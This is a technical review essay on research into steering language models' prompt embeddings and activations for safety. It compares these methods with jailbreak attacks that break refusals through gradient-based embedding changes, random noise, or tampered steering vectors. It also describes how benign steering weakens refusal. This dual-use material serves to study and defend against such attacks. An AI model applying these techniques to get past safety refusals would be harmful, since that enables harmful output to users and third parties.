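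On Llama 3.1, Saglam and Kalogerias compared their method with three other defences that work while the model runs. SmoothLLM makes random changes to the characters of the prompt and takes a majority vote of the replies. AdaSteer, a form of activation steering, changes the model's internal activations and not its input. RESTA adds random noise to the embeddings. On WildJailbreak, SmoothLLM reduced the number of flagged prompts from 218 to 122, AdaSteer to 85 and RESTA to 199. On HarmBench, SmoothLLM reduced the number from 17 to 13, while AdaSteer and RESTA raised it to 22 and 25. None of the three had access to the moderation service, which Saglam and Kalogerias's method could consult as often as it needed.

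### The scorer that stops the search also grades it

Every successful search ends with a score below 0.1 because that is the stopping condition. For the four larger models, the highest final score on each benchmark was between 0.096 and 0.100, as expected if the reported score is the one that ended the search. The detoxification study checked its result with a second scorer, but the study of aligned models did not.

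The moderation service also doesn't measure whether a model complied. A refusal that repeats the harmful request can get a high score, as Saglam and Kalogerias note, so some of the flagged replies may have been refusals. The search could have cleared those flags just by making the model stop quoting the request. A harmful answer that the service fails to detect gets a low score from the start, so the search never changes it.

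A low score doesn't show that the new reply is good, because a vague, irrelevant or meaningless reply would also score low. Random changes to embeddings sometimes produced gibberish in Dubey and colleagues' attack, and perplexity rose for three of the four pretrained models in the detoxification study. Saglam and Kalogerias report no perplexity or other measure of quality for the aligned models.

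A provider with the same moderation service could get a perfect score much more simply by withholding every reply that scores 0.1 or more and sending a fixed refusal instead. This would take one score per prompt, and it would also handle the 59 prompts on which the search failed with Gemma 3. Steering is only worth the extra time if the steered replies are more useful than a refusal. Saglam and Kalogerias stress that their method leaves the model free to answer helpfully, but they don't measure how often it does.

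Saglam and Kalogerias tested their method on 210 WildJailbreak prompts that look like attacks but ask for nothing harmful. The average score fell slightly on all five models, for instance from 0.017 to 0.009 on Llama 3.1, and they conclude that the method leaves safe replies intact. This must be true for most of the prompts, because a reply that scores below 0.1 never enters the search. For harmless prompts whose first reply scored above 0.1, the study reports only that the score came down. Refusing these prompts would also have lowered the score, so the test doesn't show whether the models still answered them.

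### How much the estimated direction contributes

It is also unclear whether the estimated gradient has much to do with the method's success. A prompt of 50 tokens in Llama 3.1 has 50 × 4,096 = 204,800 adjustable numbers, and the method uses eight probes. If the score were linear near X, each probe would reveal the slope along one random direction, and eight probes would reveal almost nothing about the other 204,792. The expected cosine similarity between the estimate and the true gradient would be roughly

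√(8 / 204,800) ≈ 0.006

A step along the estimated gradient would lower the score by only 0.6 percent as much as an equally long step along the true gradient, or by about 2 percent as much for a 12-token prompt in GPT-2 Large. It would still be better than a random step, which is typically about a third as well aligned with the true gradient and raises the score half of the time. Saglam and Kalogerias describe their method as near-optimal steering under standard assumptions, but the estimate gets close to the true gradient only with many more probes than they use.

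The lengths of the probes and steps are another reason to doubt that the method follows a slope downhill. For Llama 3.1, μ is 0.1 and η is 1.3. A probe therefore shifts the 50-token matrix by about 0.1 × √204,800 ≈ 45, while the step moves it by only 1.3, if ‖g‖ is the length of the whole matrix. Imagine the best possible case, in which all eight probes cut the score from 0.60 to zero. If the score fell in a straight line, the step would lower it by

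√8 × 0.60 × 1.3/45 ≈ 0.05

and leave it at 0.55. In the experiments, however, Llama 3.1 needed one step on average to get below 0.1. The score must have dropped abruptly, presumably because the model switched from one kind of reply to another.

Saglam and Kalogerias similarly think that the prompts that enter the search on Llama 3.1 lie next to a broad region of safe replies, so even a crude direction is good enough. They point out that one step usually takes the score far below the threshold, and they see their failed attempt to run the search in reverse as a sign that refusals occupy a broad region. But if the safe region is that broad and close, a step in a random direction might reach it too.

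The obvious control is to take random steps of the same length, score each reply and stop at the first one below 0.1. Neither study includes this, in its main text or appendices, or the simpler control of sampling new replies from the unchanged prompt until one scores low. Without these controls, it is unclear how much of the result comes from the estimated direction and how much from making several attempts and using a scorer to choose among them.

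Some of the results suggest that the direction matters little. On Llama 3.1, one probe worked about as well as 32. With one probe, g is a multiple of the random matrix U₁, so the scorer only determines whether X moves towards U₁ or away from it. The method also did worst on Gemma 3, even though that model's embeddings have only 1,152 numbers each, which should make the estimate for a 50-token prompt about twice as accurate as for Llama 3.1. However, more probes did help slightly on Gemma 3.

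Some evidence also suggests that the direction matters. The detoxification study included 23,679 prompts from BOLD, a mostly innocuous set about people, professions and beliefs. According to the published pseudocode, this version of the method takes one step before first comparing the score with the threshold, so even prompts with a harmless continuation got a step. On Llama 3.1, the average highest score fell from 0.044 to 0.032, and perplexity barely changed. Only 0.3 percent of the prompts had a toxic continuation to begin with, so stopping at a good reply can explain little of the drop. The other three models showed similar declines. There is no obvious reason for a purely random step to make replies less toxic on average, though it might do so by making the text blander.

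In both studies, the adjusted prompts still decoded to their original text. They probably would have done so whether or not the replies became safer, because the adjustments were short steps along a combination of eight random matrices, which is close to a random direction.

### Voting over noisy embeddings

Random noise can serve as a defence without any scorer. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) introduced RESTA, the noise-based method in the comparison above. RESTA makes ten copies of the prompt embeddings and adds different noise to the user's part of each. The model predicts the next token from every copy, and the most common prediction is added to the reply. If six copies lead to "Sorry" and four to "Sure", the reply begins with "Sorry". After 20 tokens the voting ends, and the model continues from the original embeddings and the opening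 it has written. Like many attacks, RESTA relies on the opening of a reply to influence the rest.

The idea is that noise destroys the exact details an adversarial prompt depends on but preserves the meaning of an ordinary request. Hase and colleagues tested this on ready-made prompts from three attacks, GCG, PAIR and RS. PAIR uses a second language model to write persuasive prompts, and RS combines a handwritten template with a random search for a string. The researchers measured usefulness with AlpacaEval, which records how often a judge model prefers the model's replies over fixed reference replies, and IFEval, which records the share of prompts whose checkable instructions the model follows.

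| Model and attack | Attack success before | Attack success after | AlpacaEval before | AlpacaEval after | IFEval before | IFEval after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B, GCG, less noise | 94 | 9 | 61.5 | 57.7 | 47 | 31.4 |
| Vicuna 13B, GCG, more noise | 94 | 2 | 61.5 | 50.3 | 47 | 27.5 |
| Vicuna 13B, PAIR, less noise | 84.1 | 50 | 61.5 | 60.5 | 47 | 44.4 |
| Vicuna 13B, PAIR, more noise | 84.1 | 30.4 | 61.5 | 50.3 | 47 | 27.5 |
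| Vicuna 13B, RS | 96 | 44 | 61.5 | 59.2 | 47 | 34.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, RS | 69 | 0 | 51 | 48.9 | 38.3 | 36.8 |

Noise worked best against GCG, whose strings are fragile. It worked much less well against PAIR, which persuades through the meaning of the text, because that meaning survives the noise. WildJailbreak's role play is closer to PAIR than to GCG, which may be why RESTA achieved so little in Saglam and Kalogerias's comparison. They also used a different model and type of noise, and voted on only ten tokens.

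How much usefulness the model loses depends on the benchmark. Adding enough noise to cut GCG's success rate to 9 percent lowered Vicuna's AlpacaEval score by less than four points but its IFEval score by a third. With SmoothLLM, GCG succeeded 7 percent of the time, but Vicuna scored lower on both benchmarks than it did with noise, at 27.8 on AlpacaEval and 24 on IFEval.

Hase and colleagues also varied the direction of the noise. Against PAIR, the best trade-off came from noise along each embedding's own direction, which mainly changes the embedding's length. Noise in all directions disrupted both attacks and ordinary requests even when it was much smaller. This suggests that direction carries more of an embedding's meaning than length does, at least in Vicuna.

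RESTA is the closest method to the missing random control, but it can't replace it. RESTA doesn't score replies or retry, and it works only if the noise pushes most of the copies towards a refusal, whereas a search that stops at the first safe reply needs only one success.

Noise can also make a model less safe. Dubey and colleagues used it to break refusals of direct requests, and in Saglam and Kalogerias's test, RESTA increased the number of flagged replies to direct requests from 17 to 25. A difference of eight in 400 could be due to chance, but it is consistent with Dubey and colleagues' results. Noise may reduce harmful output when an attack has already got past the model's refusal, but increase it when the refusal is still in place.

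### A learned safety prompt

The search by Saglam and Kalogerias has to be repeated for every prompt. A provider could instead train a single soft prompt that makes the model safer and place it in front of every request. *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Yin and colleagues, 2024) does this with safety prompts, the standing instructions that tell a model to avoid harmful content.

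One study tested how safety prompts written in ordinary text affect eight chat models with about 7 billion parameters. It recorded the models' activations on pairs of harmful and harmless questions with the same verb, such as how to dispose of evidence after a crime and how to dispose of recyclable materials. The activations for the two kinds of question were already easy to tell apart without a safety prompt, and adding one didn't noticeably separate them further. Instead, the prompt moved both sets of activations in a direction that made refusal more likely, which explains why safety prompts also cause refusals of harmless questions. Llama 2 refused 21 of 100 harmless questions with its standard safety prompt, compared with 4 without it.

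Their method, called DRO, starts from the embeddings of a written safety prompt and adjusts them by gradient descent. It first fits a simple formula that estimates from the activations how strongly a model leans towards refusal. Call this estimate r with the learned prompt and r₀ with the original text. The loss for a harmful question is

−log σ(r − r₀), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

For harmful questions, if the learned prompt raises the estimate of refusal by 2, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13. For harmless questions the sign is reversed, so training makes refusal less likely. A similar term keeps harmful and harmless questions distinguishable, and a penalty discourages changes to the activations in directions unrelated to refusal or harmfulness.

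With 200 training questions, DRO reduced both kinds of mistake. The table gives averages over the eight models, in percent. The harmful requests included 100 from AdvBench and 100 from a similar set, MaliciousInstruct.

| Safety prompt | Complied, AdvBench | Complied, MaliciousInstruct | Refused, harmless questions | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 10.3 | 9.8 | 7.1 | 62.5 |
| Learned with DRO | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 63.5 |
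| Learned without the penalty | 1.0 | 1.5 | not compared here | 52.6 |

Most of the gain on AdvBench comes from the first version of Mistral's chat model, which complied with 62 of the 100 requests with the original text and 6 with the learned prompt. Four of the other models had complied with two or fewer with the original text. On MaliciousInstruct, the improvement was spread across more models.

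Without the penalty, the models were at least as safe but wrote much worse answers to ordinary requests, losing almost 11 points on AlpacaEval. An evaluation that measured only harmful replies would have ranked them first. The same could happen in a search that uses only a moderation score.

Zheng and colleagues also decoded their learned prompts. They trained 24, one for each combination of eight models and three starting texts. Eighteen decoded exactly to their starting text, and the other six differed slightly. These prompts were trained with true gradients over many steps, whereas Saglam and Kalogerias used a few nearly random steps, so the prompts are better evidence that a useful direction can lie within the nearest-token regions.

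DRO requires the weights for training but adds no search when the model is in use. Its learned prompts also reduced average compliance under GCG from 13.3 percent with the original text to 3.1 percent. The attack strings came from Llama 2 and were not optimised against the learned prompts. Hase and colleagues likewise used attack prompts that others had prepared, so neither result shows how well the defence would work against an attacker who optimises against it.

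## Whether steering and attack are the same operation

Steering and attacking both look for a matrix X, close to the original prompt embeddings X₀, that gives a low value of some objective J:

minimise J(X) subject to D(X, X₀) ≤ ε

Here D measures how far X has moved, and ε is the limit on D. Some methods have no fixed limit and instead add a multiple of D to J. When Saglam and Kalogerias steer aligned models, J is the harm score of the reply, h(f(X)). When Li and colleagues attack a model, J is −log p(y | X), which is low if the model is likely to begin its reply with the cooperative opening y.

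In this sense, steering and attack are the same operation with different objectives. Replacing h with 1 − h makes the steering method search for harmful replies, and setting the attack's target y to a refusal turns the attack into a defence.

*Latent-space Attacks for Refusal Evasion in Language Models* (2026) treats suppressing refusals as a minimisation over shifts added to the activations at each layer. This description also covers activation steering. In one special case, the shift has the same direction for every prompt, which gives the kind of fixed vector that steering often uses. Changing the prompt embeddings corresponds to a single shift before the first layer.

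### Differences of mechanism, purpose and control

The table compares Saglam and Kalogerias's method for aligned models with Li and colleagues' attack.

| | Steering | Attack | Kind of difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies favoured | Harmless ones | Ones that comply with a harmful request | Purpose |
| What the objective measures | Harm score of a finished reply | Probability of a chosen opening | Mechanism |
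| Information about the gradient | Estimate from a few trial replies | Exact gradient, by backpropagation | Mechanism |
| Embeddings changed | Every row, including the markers around the user's text | The same | None |
| Closeness to X₀ | Fixed step length and a limit on cosine similarity | Penalty on squared distance | Mechanism |
| Stopping rule | First reply that scores below 0.1, or ten rounds | Fixed number of steps, then a check for refusal phrases | Mechanism |
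| Who runs it | Someone who wants safer replies, such as a provider | Someone who wants an answer that the model refuses to give | Control |

Differences in mechanism affect how well a search works, but none is unique to attack or steering. Zheng and colleagues used exact gradients to train a safety prompt. Dubey and colleagues broke refusals with random noise and no gradients, while Hase and colleagues used random noise as a defence. Stopping at the first success isn't unique to steering either, since Dubey and colleagues' attack draws new noise only after a refusal.

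*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) uses the same method for benign steering and for attack. The method searches for a string of text that imitates a steering vector's effect on the model's activations. The paper applies it to a harmless direction associated with German and to a direction against refusal. Without any added string, four models answered between one and three of 22 harmful prompts. The optimised strings raised the rate, but the effect was much weaker than for German. Refusal may be harder to shift than the choice of language, but a test with 22 prompts, limited to real tokens, can't establish why.

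The last row of the table concerns who performs the operation, not how it is calculated. A provider that steers its own model acts within its authority, while a user who bypasses the model's refusals usually acts against the developer's wishes. With a downloaded model, the same person can do both using the same access.

### The failed reversal

If steering and attack differ only in their objective, reversing the steering method should produce an attack. Saglam and Kalogerias tried this and report that it "failed to produce meaningfully harmful outputs". They mention the experiments in one paragraph and give no figures. They don't say which models or requests they used, or how many attempts they made.

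They explain the failure in two ways. One is that aligned models' ordinary replies already have low harm scores, so the differences between trial replies are mostly noise and give the search no usable direction. The other is that safety training creates a broad region around a prompt where the model keeps refusing, and the narrow regions where it complies are too far away for small random probes to reach. They conclude that the failure is indirect evidence that safety training makes the region around aligned behaviour hard for "low-budget attacks" to exploit, more than it is a limitation of the search.

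The first explanation weakens this conclusion, because a search without a usable signal would fail whether or not harmful points were nearby. Its failure is therefore weak evidence that there are none.

### Why a flat harm score gives no direction

Suppose that every reply near X₀ is a refusal with a harm score of 0.003. This is realistic, since the median score on HarmBench was 0.004 for both Llama 3.1 and gpt-oss-20b before any steering. With μ at 0.1, as for Llama 3.1, the slope along every probe is

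(0.003 − 0.003) / 0.1 = 0

and the estimated gradient is zero.

Real scores vary a little. One probe might score 0.004 and another 0.002, perhaps because the model worded its refusal differently. These scores give tiny slopes of 0.01 and −0.01. But all steps have the same length, so the search wanders, moving as far in response to this noise as it would to a fall from 0.9 to zero.

A refusal that repeats the request can get a high harm score. Even if a reversed search has a real slope to follow, it might therefore only make the model quote more of the request while still refusing.

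The objective that Li and colleagues use can improve long before the model stops refusing. The invented figures below follow a successful attack.

| Stage | Probability p of the cooperative opening | −log p | Harm score of the usual reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10⁻⁹ | 20.7 | 0.003 |
| Early progress | 10⁻⁶ | 13.8 | 0.003 |
| Later progress | 10⁻³ | 6.9 | 0.003 |
| End | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The loss falls at every stage, but nearly all the replies are refusals until the end. The attack can use the early progress because it measures the probability the model assigns to the opening, which rises before the opening appears in a reply.

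The two objectives are closely related. If the model gives a harmful reply with score h₁ with probability p, and otherwise a refusal with score h₀, the average score is

S = p h₁ + (1 − p) h₀

and, treating h₁ and h₀ as fixed, its gradient is

∇S = (h₁ − h₀) p ∇log p

The average harm score therefore rises in the same direction as log p, but its slope is the slope of log p multiplied by (h₁ − h₀) p. At the start of the invented attack, this factor is about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰, and a search that learns only from finished replies would need roughly a billion of them to see one harmful reply. At p = 0.5, the factor is about 0.4, and a handful of replies can be enough to estimate the slope.

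*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same problem from the attacker's side. It proposes an objective that scores replies for harm and makes the more harmful ones more likely. Sampling replies from an aligned model is inefficient at first because so few are harmful. The paper also shows that aiming for one cooperative reply is a special case of its objective, in which that reply has a reward of 1 and is the only one sampled. In that case, the attacker supplies the reply in advance instead of waiting for the model to produce it.

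Steering mostly avoids the problem because it searches only when the first reply scores above the threshold. A reversed search would have to start from low scores, where the steering search stops.

When Saglam and Kalogerias lowered the stopping threshold for Llama 3.1 to 0.01, the search still needed fewer than two rounds on average and brought the mean score down to 0.001. They take this as a sign that the score is steep near the boundary between safe and harmful replies. If the score is flat on both sides of that boundary, the steep drop helps only a search that starts near it. Steering would also struggle with a model whose replies were equally harmful at every nearby point.

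### Harmful points that small random probes miss

The second explanation may be right about random probes, but the model could still be open to attack. In the earlier example, the score is a weighted sum of 4,096 numbers, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1. If the model refuses because the score is −1, a shift of 0.16 in the best direction is enough to reach the boundary, but a random shift of length 1, six times as long, would succeed less than once in 10²³ tries.

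This model would appear to refuse everywhere nearby if someone tested it only with small random shifts, but someone with the gradient could cross the boundary in one short step. Long enough random shifts would also start to work, with about one in six getting an answer at length 10.

This simple example is consistent with the main results. Small probes keep producing refusals, as Saglam and Kalogerias suggest. Li and colleagues, guided by the exact gradient, obtained harmful answers with changes that left the decoded prompt the same. Dubey and colleagues succeeded with noise that was large relative to the embeddings. *Embedding Poisoning* similarly found that slight changes to Llama 2's embeddings still led to refusals, larger ones could produce harmful replies, and still larger ones made its replies go off topic. Real models aren't linear, so the example shows only that these findings are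 compatible.

Dubey and colleagues' result is especially relevant because they attacked Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models that Saglam and Kalogerias steered. Their attack needed fewer than two attempts on average and no gradients, which is a low budget. The claim about low-budget attacks holds only if their noise took the prompt outside the neighbourhood Saglam and Kalogerias meant, or if the moderation service would have rated many of the answers as harmless. Both are possible, because Saglam and Kalogerias call their probes small but don't give their length relative to the embeddings, and Dubey and colleagues counted partial answers as unsafe.

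A reversed search might also find a harmful reply and still end with a refusal, if it kept the design of the published steering procedure. In that procedure, the steps are much shorter than the probes. For a HarmBench prompt of average length, about 18 tokens, a probe in Llama 3.1 moves the matrix by about 27 and a step by 1.3. If one probe produced a harmful reply, the next step would go at most 5 percent of the way towards that probe. The procedure also returns the best of the points it has stepped to, never a probe.

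### Limits of the comparison

Li and colleagues show that some aligned models have harmful points so close to the original prompt that they decode to the same text, but their results don't show that the models in the failed reversal had such points. The two teams had no model in common, though both used models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families in different sizes or versions.

The two methods also define closeness differently, one by limiting the angle between X and X₀ and the other by penalising squared distance. Both teams found that their changed prompts decoded to the original text, but two points in the same nearest-token region can be far apart. Li and colleagues' harmful points may therefore lie further from X₀ than any point the reversed search reached.

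The budgets are hard to compare too. The steering search runs for at most ten rounds, and each round evaluates the current reply and eight probes, for a maximum of 90 evaluations per prompt. The attack uses gradient steps, and one gradient provides far more information than one harm score. Schwinn and colleagues' attack runs faster than steering, but because it adds rows to the prompt, it provides little information about the area around the original embeddings.

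The comparison also can't separate the effect of the objective from the effect of the gradient. Li and colleagues had an objective that varies while the model refuses, and they had its exact gradient. The reversed search had neither. With so few probes, it would have found only a rough direction even if its objective had varied smoothly.

A direct test would run both objectives with both kinds of gradient, using the same models, requests, distance limit and judge. It would also repeat the reversal on the pretrained version of each model. If the reversal worked there and failed only after safety training, Saglam and Kalogerias would have better evidence that the training caused the failure, though the cause might still be a flatter score. No one appears to have published such a test, a reply to the claim about the reversal, or an attempt to replicate it since the two papers came out in April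 2026.

For now, the failed reversal is evidence about only one search method. Supporting the stronger claim that safety training makes the neighbourhood hard to exploit would require showing that attacks with exact gradients fail within a stated distance.

### Judgements about misuse

Saglam and Kalogerias raised the possibility of reversal themselves, before they had applied the method to aligned models. They wrote in the impact statement of their detoxification study that someone could reverse the optimisation to produce highly toxic text, and that similar ideas could serve attempts to extract sensitive information. They didn't think reversal would help a malicious person much, because the study dealt with pretrained models that only continue text. This is reasonable, since such models have had no refusal training and toxic text is easy to get from them anyway.

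That argument doesn't carry over to aligned models, which have refusals to defeat. In the later paper, Saglam and Kalogerias rely on the failed reversal instead. They deserve credit for trying the obvious misuse and reporting the result. They describe their evidence as indirect, but a reader can't judge a negative result without also knowing what they tried.

Li and colleagues, by contrast, designed their method as an attack. They acknowledge that publishing it both reveals where alignment is brittle and makes misuse easier. In their view, defences that look for suspicious text added to a prompt may miss attacks that leave the text unchanged, so defenders need to test against such attacks. To limit misuse, they say they release material for evaluation and reproduction, not a ready-made attack tool. But this material includes source code and experiment scripts, so a capable programmer could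 probably turn it into such a tool with modest effort.

The two positions are easier to reconcile than the claims about geometry. Saglam and Kalogerias may well be right that their code gives attackers little help, even if harmful points lie close to ordinary prompts. Schwinn and colleagues had already published a more direct attack in 2024, so an attacker with the model's weights has no reason to reverse a steering method that learns only from finished replies.

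## Harmless steering that weakens refusal

Steering a chat model towards a format, a language or a tone can unintentionally make it less safe, so that it answers requests it used to refuse. Most of the evidence concerns activation steering, which changes the model's internal activations without changing the prompt.

### Changing activations instead of the prompt

A common recipe for a steering vector starts with pairs of texts that differ in one trait, such as the same question with and without a request for bullet points. The developer averages the model's activations on each side and subtracts, much as Arditi and colleagues did to find the refusal direction. When the model runs, a program adds a multiple of the resulting vector v at a chosen layer:

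h ← h + αv

Here h is the activation at one position and α sets the strength of the steering.

A change to the prompt's embeddings is applied before the first layer and only at the prompt's token positions. A steering vector is usually added partway through the model. It is typically the same at every position, and many methods also add it at each token of the answer.

The same geometry may still apply to changes in the embeddings. If such a change moves a later activation by u, the refusal component r̂ · h changes by r̂ · u, just as if someone had added u directly. But u depends on the prompt and the layers in between, so a developer can't determine it from the embedding change alone. The success rates for activation steering are therefore weak evidence of how large the effect would be for embeddings.

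### A trait that points partly away from refusal

The proposed cause is that the direction for a harmless trait may partly oppose the refusal direction. Suppose activations have two components, the refusal direction r̂ is (1, 0), and the model refuses when the component along r̂ is above 1. The model then refuses a harmful request that produces the activation (1.2, 0.5).

Let the trait direction be t = (−0.3, 0.954), which has length one and a cosine of −0.3 with r̂. A unit step along t moves the activation to (0.9, 1.454). This lowers the refusal component from 1.2 to 0.9, so the model answers. If the request's wording already discourages refusal, the component might start at 1.05, and a fifth of a step would be enough. With a cosine of +0.3, a unit step would strengthen refusal, and the model might start to refuse harmless requests.

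The side effect is easy to remove in this example, but harder to remove in real models. Subtracting the refusal component from t leaves (0, 0.954), which doesn't affect refusal and still moves the activation 0.91 along the trait direction.

### Experiments with formats and traits

Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, steered Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B with two kinds of vector, one meant to produce replies in JSON, a text format that programs can read, and the other to increase compliance. The JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON replies on Llama 2 from 61 to 74 percent, and the compliance vector reduced refusals of harmless requests on Gemma from 18 to 1 percent.

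The researchers then gave the models 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, without any attack. The JSON vector raised the share of harmful answers from 0 to 11.5 percent on Llama 2, and the compliance vector raised it from 2 to 38.5 percent on Llama 3.

The compliance result is not very surprising, because the compliance vector is a refusal vector with its sign reversed, even though the researchers built it from harmless requests. Steering toward JSON is the better test of harmless steering, but the main experiments don't include a written instruction to reply in JSON. Refusals rarely come as JSON, so requiring the format might weaken refusal whether the developer does it by steering or by written instruction.

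Steering also helped attackers who could only type text. An automated attack that rewrites harmful requests succeeded on 77 percent of them with the ordinary Llama 2 and on 88.75 percent with the JSON vector. With another attack, PAIR, the rate rose from 10 to 14 percent, a difference of only two requests out of 50. These figures come from the preprint of *Steering Externalities*. The abstract of the conference version mentions steering for truthfulness and reasoning instead, so the experiments may have changed.

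Xiong and colleagues found that steering changed the model's next-token probabilities most at the first few tokens of a reply, which fits Qi and colleagues' account of shallow alignment. They also used t-SNE to map activations in two dimensions, and JSON steering moved 58.2 percent of harmful prompts to the harmless side of the map. This is weaker evidence because t-SNE distorts distances.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested the geometric explanation more directly in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. They steered six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters towards various traits and measured how often the models answered the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. None of the traits is explicitly about refusal, though some, such as sycophancy and hallucination, are not harmless. A vector for "self-awareness" raised the attack success rate on Qwen2.5 14B from 4 to 42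 percent, and combining the vector with a simple attack template raised the rate to 80 percent.

A trait's meaning predicted its effect poorly. For example, steering towards opposition to LGBTQ rights made models harder to attack, but also made them refuse harmless requests more often. The cosine between the trait vector and the refusal direction was a much better predictor. With a template that dictates how the reply must begin, it explained at least 85 percent of the variation between traits in five of the six models. On Qwen2.5 7B, each 0.1 decrease in cosine was associated with an increase in attack success of about 12.5 percentage points per unit of steering strength. The smallest model showed no such relation. The published statistics imply only about nine traits per model, so the fit may look tighter than it would with more traits.

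Li, Fastowski and colleagues also conclude that larger models are more sensitive to this overlap, since the relation was steeper in them. But strength is measured in multiples of the steering vector, and vectors may be longer in larger models, which may explain some of the apparent sensitivity. A later study halved the strength for Qwen2.5 14B because its activations are larger.

### Removing the part that weakens refusal

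Overlap with the refusal direction does not appear to be the whole cause. Removing it solved the problem in two dimensions, but when Li, Fastowski and colleagues removed it in language models, the effect on attack success typically shrank by only 15 to 25 percent. For Qwen2.5 14B under the template that dictates an opening, the average change fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points.

They offer two explanations. Refusal may depend on several directions, so a vector at right angles to one can still oppose another. Later layers may also turn the remaining vector into something that opposes refusal. If either is right, the cosine could be a good warning sign of weakened refusal without being its main cause.

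Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, therefore used an optimiser to find the direction to remove. The goal was a direction whose removal restores refusals of harmful requests, with limits on how much the trait's effect may change and how many harmless requests the model may refuse. They tested vectors for self-awareness, power-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) under seven conditions, including three attacks not used in the optimisation. The table gives average and worst attack success rates in percent.

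| Steering vector | Qwen2.5 7B, average | Worst | Qwen2.5 14B, average | Worst | Llama 3.1 8B, average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5 | 43.5 | 9.0 | 20.6 | 1.5 | 4.7 |
| Original | 35.0 | 63.5 | 26.8 | 59.5 | 12.5 | 51.2 |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6 | 61.4 | 18.8 | 35.9 | 10.8 | 51.4 |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7 | 29.5 | 7.5 | 20.3 | 2.3 | 8.3 |

Removing the standard refusal direction undid 45 percent of the average increase on Qwen2.5 14B, but only about 15 percent on the other two models. Removing the learned direction brought the average close to or below the unsteered model's. Li and Kasneci report that the vectors kept their intended effect with little change in false refusals.

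They infer that the part of a vector that weakens safety can be separated from the part that produces the trait. The repair clearly works in these tests, but on Qwen2.5 7B the corrected vector made the model harder to attack than it was without steering. The objective allows this because it rewards extra refusal of harmful requests. The corrected vector therefore combines a trait with some safety steering.

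### Random directions

Steering can weaken refusal even when the vector has no meaning. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) added random vectors to the activations of several open models and tested the models on JailbreakBench. Harmful compliance rose from 0 to between 1 and 13 percent according to the revised abstract, though the first version gave higher figures.

They also steered with features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many directions, each ideally standing for one concept. Features for benign concepts such as "brand identity" could also get past refusals. In the first version of the paper, they described these features as more dangerous than random vectors, but in the revised abstract they call the two comparable. If so, there is little reason to think the concepts themselves weaken refusal.

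Overlap with a single refusal direction doesn't explain well why random vectors can weaken refusal. In thousands of dimensions, a random vector barely overlaps with that direction, and it is as likely to strengthen refusal as to weaken it. A vector that got the model to answer one previously refused request often failed on others, which is odd if all refusals depend on the same direction.

Refusal may also weaken because many of the added vectors were longer than the activations themselves. Transformers usually rescale activations before each operation, so adding a long vector shrinks the original components. Suppose the activation has length 1 and the added vector has length 2 and is at right angles to it. The sum has length √5, or about 2.24, so rescaling it to length 1 reduces every original component to about 45 percent of its earlier size. This includes the refusal component, even though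 the added vector has nothing to do with refusal. This explanation is a conjecture, and as with Dubey and colleagues' random noise, it leaves open why refusal fails before comprehension.

A fall in refusals can also just mean that the model is broken. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that steering with a random feature cut refusals almost to zero on both safe and unsafe prompts, and treats this as general disruption. The judge that Korznikov and colleagues used counted incoherent replies as safe, so their figures are better evidence of harmful answers than refusal rates alone.

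### Tampered example data

An attacker can cause this side effect on purpose, because people share steering vectors and the texts used to compute them. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues, June 2026) reports that slightly altered example texts can produce a vector that has its advertised effect and also weakens refusal.

They tested vectors for Spanish, French, lowercase text and bold formatting on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. With the tampered vectors, the models answered 20 to 55 percent of harmful requests, 19 to 51 percentage points more than with clean vectors of the same kind. In six of the eight cases, the intended effect on harmless prompts stayed within seven points of the clean vector's, and in the other two it was stronger. A user who checked only whether the vector worked would have had no reason to suspect tampering. Recomputing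 the vector from the supplied texts would not help either, because the tampering is in the texts.

The clean vectors led to harmful answers less than 11 percent of the time in seven of the eight cases, but the clean lowercase vector on Gemma reached 25 percent. The researchers chose these steering strengths to suit the attacker, so an ordinary developer might see fewer harmful answers.

Removing the refusal component closed about 82 percent of the gap between tampered and clean vectors. This is far more than the 15 to 25 percent that Li, Fastowski and colleagues achieved with ordinary trait vectors, probably because the tampering was designed to align the vector against the refusal direction. An attacker who expected this defence could try to exploit another direction that controls refusal.

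### Side effects beyond refusal

Steering can also disturb behaviours other than refusal. *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark presented at ICML in 2026, measures how steering one behaviour changes others in three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Social behaviours were the most vulnerable, with losses of up to 76 percent. Steering to reduce or increase hallucination also shifted the models' political leaning, to the right in some cases and to the left in others.

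*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) compared 23 methods, including written prompts, fine-tuning and activation steering, on two Gemma 2 models. No activation method expressed the target concept more strongly than a written prompt without causing more side effects overall. On the smaller model, a tailored written prompt raised the score for expressing the concept by 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 2 and lowered the relevance score by 0.11. A simple difference-of-means vector raised the concept score by only 0.31 and lowered the relevance score by 0.27.

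The overall measure averages eleven kinds of degradation, so it is a poor guide to refusal. If one kind worsened by its full range and the others stayed the same, the average would rise by only 1/11, or about 0.09. A method could therefore do well overall and still make a model much easier to attack.

Yang and colleagues also found that weak steering sometimes improved abilities it wasn't aimed at, and that reversing the vector removed or reversed the improvement. General damage to the model wouldn't depend on the vector's sign, so the result supports the idea that concepts overlap, at least when steering is weak.

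### Steering only when needed

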